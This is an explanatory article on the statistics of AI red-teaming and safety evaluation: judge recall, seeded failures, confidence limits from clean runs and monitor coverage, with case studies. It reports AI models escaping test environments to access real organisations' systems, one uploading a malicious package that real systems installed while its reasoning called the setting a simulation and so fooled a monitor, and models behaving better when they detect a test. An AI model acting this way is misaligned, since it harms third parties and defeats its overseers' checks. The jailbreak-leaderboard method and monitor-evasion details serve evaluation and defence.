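The transport assumption has also caused trouble in animal surveys. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for a cattle disease that had a sensitivity of 83% in experiments but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75% to 80%. The planners used 80%, so they needed to test 106 herds to detect a prevalence of 3.5%. With the Bulgarian figure, they would have needed to test 144.

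When a judge's recall on seeded failures differs from its recall on real ones, the reason is usually that recall varies by kind of failure and the seeds don't match the real mix. For example, a judge might catch 95% of type A failures and 20% of type B failures.

| | Type A | Type B | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80% |
| Natural failures | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35% |

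If recall estimated from the seeds is 80% but recall on natural failures is 35%, a model with a true failure rate of 0.055% would have about a 15% chance of a clean run, so 0.055% would not be a 95% upper limit.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias from reusing error rates in this way. When people check every flag, their formula simplifies to

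expected estimate = true rate × (recall on natural failures / recall on seeds).

In the example the ratio is 35/80, so the corrected failure rate would on average be less than half the true one.

They study the success rate of AI agents. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In a simulated comparison of four agents, a correction with one fixed pair of error rates produced 95% intervals that contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time. The correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. When people instead labelled a random sample of each agent's runs, the intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time.

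A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of variation. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, a scorer with a good overall F1 score (0.92) had false positive rates between 3% and 33%, depending on which of six prompt styles produced the response. After correcting for each style separately, two of them differed by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to 20. The study had too few labels for this correction.

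### Limits by stratum

One remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each stratum. In the running example, the developer used 20 seeds for each of three attack types. If the 10,000 outputs are also split equally, each type has about 3,333. With no confirmed failures, the upper limit for the confirmed rate within a type is 0.111%, and dividing this by the type's recall limit gives the value in the last column.

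| Attack type | Seeds caught, of 20 | 97.5% lower limit for recall | 95% upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20 | 83% | 0.13% |
| Role-play | 18 | 68% | 0.16% |
| Encoded text | 10 | 27% | 0.41% |

Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own. For all three to hold together at 95%, the developer would have to divide the 5% chance of error further, which would make the limits wider.

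The whole campaign also has a simple limit that doesn't depend on the mix of natural failures. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recalls for each type, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Dividing the campaign's 0.0369% by the lowest recall limit, 27%, gives 0.14%. This is two and a half times the original 0.055%, but it holds even if every natural failure came from encoded text. The 5% doesn't need to be divided further, because the result is wrong only if the limit for q or the limit for the worst type is wrong.

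A stratum with no seeds and no re-review has a lower limit of zero on recall, so its failure rate could be anything up to 100%. If 500 of the 10,000 outputs came from an attack that the developer never seeded, the upper limit on the whole campaign's failure rate could not be below 5%. Ameur and colleagues treat such gaps the same way. In one of their examples, 20% of an agent's runs were of a type with no labelled cases, so they reported only that the agent's success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. When they assumed that the judge graded those runs as accurately as the others, the estimate was 43.1%, which was outside the range.

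People can close most of the gap by reading a small random sample of the unseeded outputs. If they read 50 of the 500 and find none harmful, the 97.5% upper limit on that stratum's failure rate is about 7%. The stratum then adds 0.36 percentage points to the limit for the whole campaign instead of 5.

Stratifying helps only with differences the team has thought of. If the encoded-text seeds are more blatant than the natural failures from encoded text, that stratum's limit is also too low.

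### Seeds and re-review on the same clean run

The running example now has several possible limits, all from the same 10,000 outputs.

| Method | 95% upper limit | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge treated as perfect | 0.03% | The judge misses nothing |
| 48 of 60 seeds caught | 0.055% | Natural failures are as easy to catch as the seeds overall |
| Lowest recall among three attack types | 0.14% | The same, within each attack type |
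| People re-review 600 outputs and find none harmful | 0.5% | People recognise harm when they read it |

Re-review gives an upper limit nine times as high as the seeds do, but it needs no assumption about the judge. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits as the default for that reason. Their advice suits success rates of around 50%, where a few hundred labels are informative. For rare harm, a random audit of practical size cannot bring the upper limit far below 0.5%.

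A judge with recall r that grades n outputs provides about as much information as people reading r × n of them. If recall were known, the two methods would be equally informative when the judge caught only 6% of natural failures, because a clean run of 10,000 outputs would then be equivalent to 600 human readings. The seeds can therefore overstate recall by a large factor before re-review becomes the better source, although the 0.055% figure would be wrong long before that.

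The data can also be combined. If people find no harm in the 600 outputs they read and confirm no flags among the other 9,400, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ × (1 − rp)⁹⁴⁰⁰,

which for small p is close to the probability of finding nothing in 600 + 9,400r outputs with a perfect judge. With recall at its lower limit of 67.7%, that is about 6,960 outputs, and the limit falls from 0.055% to 0.053%. Re-review adds little precision here, but it provides a fallback. If the seeds turn out to be unrepresentative, the developer can still claim 0.5%.

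The clearest report gives both figures with their assumptions. The developer could state that the failure rate is below 0.5% if the reviewers can recognise harm, and below 0.053% if the judge also catches natural failures as often as it catches seeds. Choosing whichever limit looks better after seeing the results would raise the chance of error above 5%. Re-reviewing more outputs until the limit looks low enough would do the same, unless the method allows for repeated looks. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every simulated run, the intervals all contained the true value in only 53.5% of their simulations. A method designed for continuous monitoring raised that to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

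Sometimes the two sources clash. Suppose the seeds give 0.055%, but the reviewers find a harmful output that the judge passed. If both of the limits behind the 0.055% hold, the share of outputs that are harmful and missed is at most

0.0369% × (1 − 0.677) / 0.677 = 0.018%.

A random sample of 600 would then include at least one such output up to 10% of the time, and two or more about 0.5% of the time. Finding one is therefore a warning that the seeds were too easy or the wrong kind, and finding two is strong evidence of it.

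The developer should first have someone else read the find, since a false find is likely when harm is this rare. If the find is real, the developer should report the re-review limit, because it does not rely on the assumption now in doubt. That limit rises to 0.79% after one find and to about 1.05% after two. If the developer had no seeds of the find's attack type, the recall measured for the other types may still be sound.

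In the opposite case, the judge catches only 6 of 60 seeds and re-review finds nothing. These two results are compatible. The clean run is weak evidence about the model because the judge is poor at catching failures, so the 0.5% from re-review is the better limit.

### How much a clean result proves

Kaur calculates how often an unsafe model would produce a clean result. If a team certifies any model that shows no failures on n prompts, the probability of falsely certifying a model with a true failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the team would certify the model 73% of the time using the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, and 59% of the time using the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

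Kaur assumes one fixed scoring rule and counts failures under it. With an imperfect judge, p becomes r × p, which makes false certification more likely. The "Perfect judge" column below contains Kaur's figures, and the other two apply the same formula with lower recall.

| True failure rate and outputs | Perfect judge | Recall 80% | Recall 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 520 outputs | 59% | 66% | 83% |
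| 0.1%, 2,100 outputs | 12% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.01%, 10,000 outputs | 37% | 45% | 70% |

To keep false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 outputs with a perfect judge and about 3,740 with a judge that has 80% recall. The required number always grows by a factor of 1/r. Kaur also estimates that even 100,000 prompts cannot provide useful evidence about harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Here, "useful" means that the evidence halves the odds that the model has the higher of two failure rates, one double the other. With 80% recall, that limit rises to about 1.7 in 100,000.

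A clean result is also weak evidence if the attacks would have failed against a dangerous model. Kaur's positive control checks for this by attacking a model known to be capable of the harm. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the campaign performs on dangerous and acceptable models. If it finds a failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5, even though the campaign finds failures in dangerous models just as often.

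Seeds make a positive control easier to interpret. Suppose the judge reports that 60% of attacks on the reference model succeeded, people confirm those successes, and the judge's recall on such outputs is 80%. Then about 75% of the attacks succeeded, and the judge missed a fifth of those successes. Neither seeds nor a positive control accounts for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Kaur warns that, in that case, a positive control would make a clean result seem like stronger evidence than it is.

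Correlated prompts weaken the evidence further, because any positive correlation makes a clean run more likely at a given failure rate. With ten outputs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would raise the running example's limit from 0.055% to roughly 0.10%. The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, which has no failures to compare, and must rely on earlier campaigns or a cautious guess. Stevenson reports values of 0 to 0.05 as typical for non-communicable diseases in herds, but responses to the same prompt may be much more strongly correlated.

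Reports often omit the details needed for this correction. Kaur cites, for example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which states that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts that can produce harm (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

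None of these limits extends to prompts that the red team did not test. Kaur shows this with an example in which all of a model's failures come from one kind of prompt that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all real use. The test would probably find no failures, even though the model would fail nearly every user. Better recall would not help, because the judge would almost never see outputs from those prompts. Seeding such failures would show whether the judge can recognise them, but not whether the model produces them.

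The gap between tests and real use seems large. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary use. Measuring how well such a benchmark matches real attacks would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find.

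## Published evaluations that counted judge misses

### FAR.AI's jailbreak leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how easily attackers could get leading models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as fixed attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology. They built 1,500 attacks from 67 mostly public techniques. They made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

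To count as universal, an attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then 12 of 24, then 54 of 72. GPT-5.4 mini graded each response for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three grades to count as a success. This rule keeps false alarms rare, but the judge misses a harmful response if it wrongly fails that response on any one grade.

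Five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 responses to check the judge. It missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, and the miss rate varied by domain. The table's last column shows the average success rate the judge would report for a jailbreak that worked on every request.

| Domain | Harmful responses missed | Miss rate (95% interval) | Reported success of a perfect jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9%) | 67% |
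| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3%) | 73% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5%) | 77% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3%) | 81% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0%) | 89% |
| All | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7–29.3%) | 76% |

These figures include a correction to the human labels. The judge and the first labels had disagreed on 84 responses, and reviewers relabelled all of them without seeing either verdict. They upheld 58 of the 74 apparent misses and reversed 16, including all five from GPT-5.5. They also decided that 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks. The corrections raised the judge's measured recall from 71.5% to 76.4%.

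The relabelling did not cover the 330 responses that both the judge and the first labeller had passed, so it could not reveal harm that both had missed. A second person had labelled 20% of the full sample, but Timm and colleagues used those labels only to measure agreement, which was good (κ = 0.80).

How the researchers sampled responses also affects the miss rate. All the true jailbreaks came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For these two models, they drew about as many responses that the judge had flagged as ones it had passed, and did not reweight the results. People found 58 harmful responses among the 206 that the judge had passed, an elusion rate of 28%. If the judge flagged half of all the responses in the runs they sampled from, its weighted recall was about 77%, close to the published figure. If it flagged only 20%, its weighted recall was about 46%.

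### Misses and the 75% threshold

A small miss rate can hide a universal jailbreak, because an attack counts as universal only if its reported success rate reaches 75%. With a recall of 90%, a jailbreak that works on 80% of requests has a reported success rate of 72% on average, which is below the threshold. FAR.AI's judge had a measured recall below 90% in every domain. Assuming independent misses, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would reach the required 54 successes out of 72 in the judge's count only about 8% of the time. For explosives, the figure is about 41%.

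Timm and colleagues did not adjust the 75% threshold, or the 50% thresholds in the earlier rounds, for these misses. They acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge found, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models because miss rates were similar. However, those rates come only from Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%). The sample also included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a true jailbreak, so the judge's recall on those models cannot be calculated. The sample included no responses from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

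Random attacks produced no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four leading models, even Grok 4.5, which had many in other domains. Developers may have protected biology better, since it is one of the two areas where they have put the most effort into safeguards, but a judge that misses a third of harmful biology responses could produce the same result. Even with such misses, a jailbreak can pass the biology threshold if the judge recognises enough of its harmful responses, as ten of the expert's attacks did against Grok 4.3.

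Correcting for recall changes the clean results a lot in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. With a perfect judge, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks would mean, at 95% confidence, that they make up at most about 0.3% of such attacks. If the judge misses harmful biology responses from Fable 5 at the measured rate of 33%, a perfect biology jailbreak would get through all three rounds only about 7% of the time, so such jailbreaks could make up to about 4% of random attacks. For perfect cyber jailbreaks, the limit stays near 0.3%. Both corrected limits treat the measured miss rates as exact, and jailbreaks that succeed less often would be harder to detect.

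The 200 responses from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are too few to rule out a universal jailbreak. None of them was a true jailbreak, which puts the share of harmful responses from those two models at no more than about 1.5%. But a single universal jailbreak would be one of 1,500 attacks and account for less than 0.1% of a model's responses, so a random sample of 200 would probably miss it.

### A gate with no connection to its judge

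Sometimes the judge detects a failure, but the software around it doesn't report it. Zhang and colleagues found this when they studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company tests the agent with simulated conversations. In one batch of 100, the final pass-or-fail verdict, which the researchers call the gate, failed none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. Catching none of 23 gives a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the gate's recall for defects like these.

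An AI judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule, so the judge's scores and notes did not affect the outcome.

In a separate set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, and all 125 passed the gate. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or confirming an order. The judge filed 113 of these under brand voice because the scoring form had no suitable heading. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, but only because the agent had returned no response.

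These notes do not establish the judge's recall, because nobody compared them with human labels. They also come from different conversations than the 23 defects, so it is unclear how many of the 23 the judge noticed. The human count may also be too low. When two people independently read 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked.

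Testing the judge and the gate separately would not have exposed the fault, because the judge would have received credit for its notes on labelled conversations and the gate would have correctly failed a crashed agent. The missing connection between them shows up only if someone seeds a known defect at the start and checks the final verdict. A few seeds are enough to find a fault this severe, since a pipeline that caught half of all defects would miss five in a row only 3% of the time.

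*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an end-to-end test of this kind in a project where AI agents write programs that check the answers of other software. The researchers planted 61 defects designed to get a passing verdict for a false claim, and the project's automatic checks missed 14, for a detection rate of 77%. Detection varied widely by class. The checks stopped all 39 defects in the largest class, but accepted all seven vacuous tests and all three defects that placed the verdict in trusted input and output code. After the researchers fixed the checks, none of the 14 got through. This is weak evidence that the checks would catch new defects, because the researchers designed the fixes with these defects in mind.

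A wrong setting can also stop a judge from running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 because a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. With the classifiers off, the lack of flags was no evidence that the roughly 50,000 people with access had used the models safely.

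Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, according to a secondary account in *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). People then read 62 of the flagged conversations and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. How much this shows about the other conversations depends on the scan's recall.

### Transcripts that nobody scanned

Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own test records shows the difference between failures that a judge misses and failures that never reach it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs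 in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first review had missed. The review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed the set that contained this incident. Staff found the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

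The share of incidents that a review catches is

share caught = share of incidents scanned × recall on scanned incidents.

The first review scanned three of the four known incidents and caught all three. No judge had seen the fourth, so a better judge would not have found it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

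If the four incidents count as seeds, catching 4 of 4 gives a 95% lower limit of 47% on the search's recall. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all four incidents came from hacking exercises built by the same outside company, and in all four a configuration error had left internet access open. Anthropic also knew about the incidents before it designed the search, and may have chosen signs it knew they contained.

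The number of incidents that could remain undetected depends heavily on how independent the four known incidents are. If they are fully independent, the 97.5% lower limit for recall is about 40%. At that recall, the search would miss all of eight further incidents less than 2.5% of the time, so with 95% confidence at most seven remain in the scanned transcripts. If the four are so alike that they count as one seed, the lower limit for recall is 2.5%, and as many as 145 could remain. Both figures assume that the search catches unknown incidents as often as known ones.

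Rereading discarded transcripts would not help much with events this rare. If people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded and found no incidents, the upper limit on the share containing incidents would still be 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts. Planting varied examples, including some with unusual signs of internet access, would test the search better.

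Anthropic also tested its monitors on the known incidents. A new monitor that reads models' written reasoning caught all of them except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, in which the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry and 15 real systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to wrongly classify the incident as having no real stakes. Seeds containing only harmful actions, without the model's reasoning, would not have exposed this weakness.

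Coverage and recall also limit what routine monitoring catches. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes two monitors that read different parts of Anthropic's internal traffic at different sampling rates. A monitor with 90% recall that reads a random tenth of the traffic would catch 9% of failures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports extending this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its AI agents. This increases the share of failures that monitors see, but not their recall on those failures.

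If the tests never provoke a failure, it cannot appear in a transcript. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the package upload. It had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within the permitted targets. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

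### Judge errors in a tool-selection limit

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, calculated how judge errors would change their published limits on agents' success rates. They studied AI agents that choose software tools from a list to which outsiders can add misleading entries. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. From 1,000 trials, they calculated a 95% upper limit on the success rate, so a low limit shows that the agent is unreliable.

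The limit was 0.20 for two kinds of misleading entry: tools with labels such as "official" that did not do the job, and near-copies that crowded out the right tool. A language model judged whether each choice was suitable. To audit the model, two of the researchers labelled 200 outcomes, 40 for each of five kinds of test, without seeing its verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. The model had accepted 8 outcomes that people labelled as failures and rejected 6 that they labelled as successes.

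Accepting a wrong choice is equivalent to missing a harmful output. The judge did this in 1 of 40 audited outcomes for the falsely labelled tools and 2 of 40 for the near-copies. Yeon and colleagues subtracted the same shares from the successes in the full experiments, which lowered the limit from 0.20 to 0.18 for the falsely labelled tools and from 0.20 to 0.15 for the near-copies.

Both changes strengthen the claim that the agent is unreliable. The judge also wrongly rejected 1 success in 40 for each kind, and correcting only for that would raise both limits to about 0.23. Applying both corrections leaves the first limit at about 0.20 and lowers the second to about 0.18.

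Forty outcomes are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, since 1 in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. If the judge wrongly rejected successes that often, the limit on the agent's success rate with misleading entries would be about 0.32. The main conclusion would still hold, because the success rate without misleading entries was at least 0.69 for every model tested. The audit was informative because more than 80% of these trials ended in failure, which gave the researchers plenty of failures to check, whereas a random audit of a clean red-team run would include few.

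### Recall in system cards

Developers usually publish their own safety results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that two versions of the model each had a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests. When the user's message also contained a jailbreak, the rates were 0.01 and 0.02. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes an earlier test of the same type, which used thousands of requests in several languages. In that test, another model graded whether the responses were correct refusals.

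A rate that rounds to 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%. The true rate could be up to about 0.65% if the grader's recall were 76%, as in FAR.AI's sample, or up to 1.3% if it were 38%, the HarmBench classifier's recall on one set of Llama 3 responses. These figures don't account for chance or false alarms. A proper limit would require the exact number of violations, the number of responses and the results of a recall test.

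FAR.AI published its judge's errors by domain and by model, along with the thresholds an attack had to pass, so readers can estimate how wrong its clean results might be. There seems to be no survey of how many developers publish comparable figures in their system cards.

Researchers who know that their judge misses harm sometimes describe their results as lower bounds. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* does this for its attack success rates because its judge missed more harmful responses than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. The description is reasonable there because the judge still marked most attacks as successful. When a judge finds no successful attacks, however, the lower bound is zero, which holds for every model and gives no reassurance about what the judge missed.
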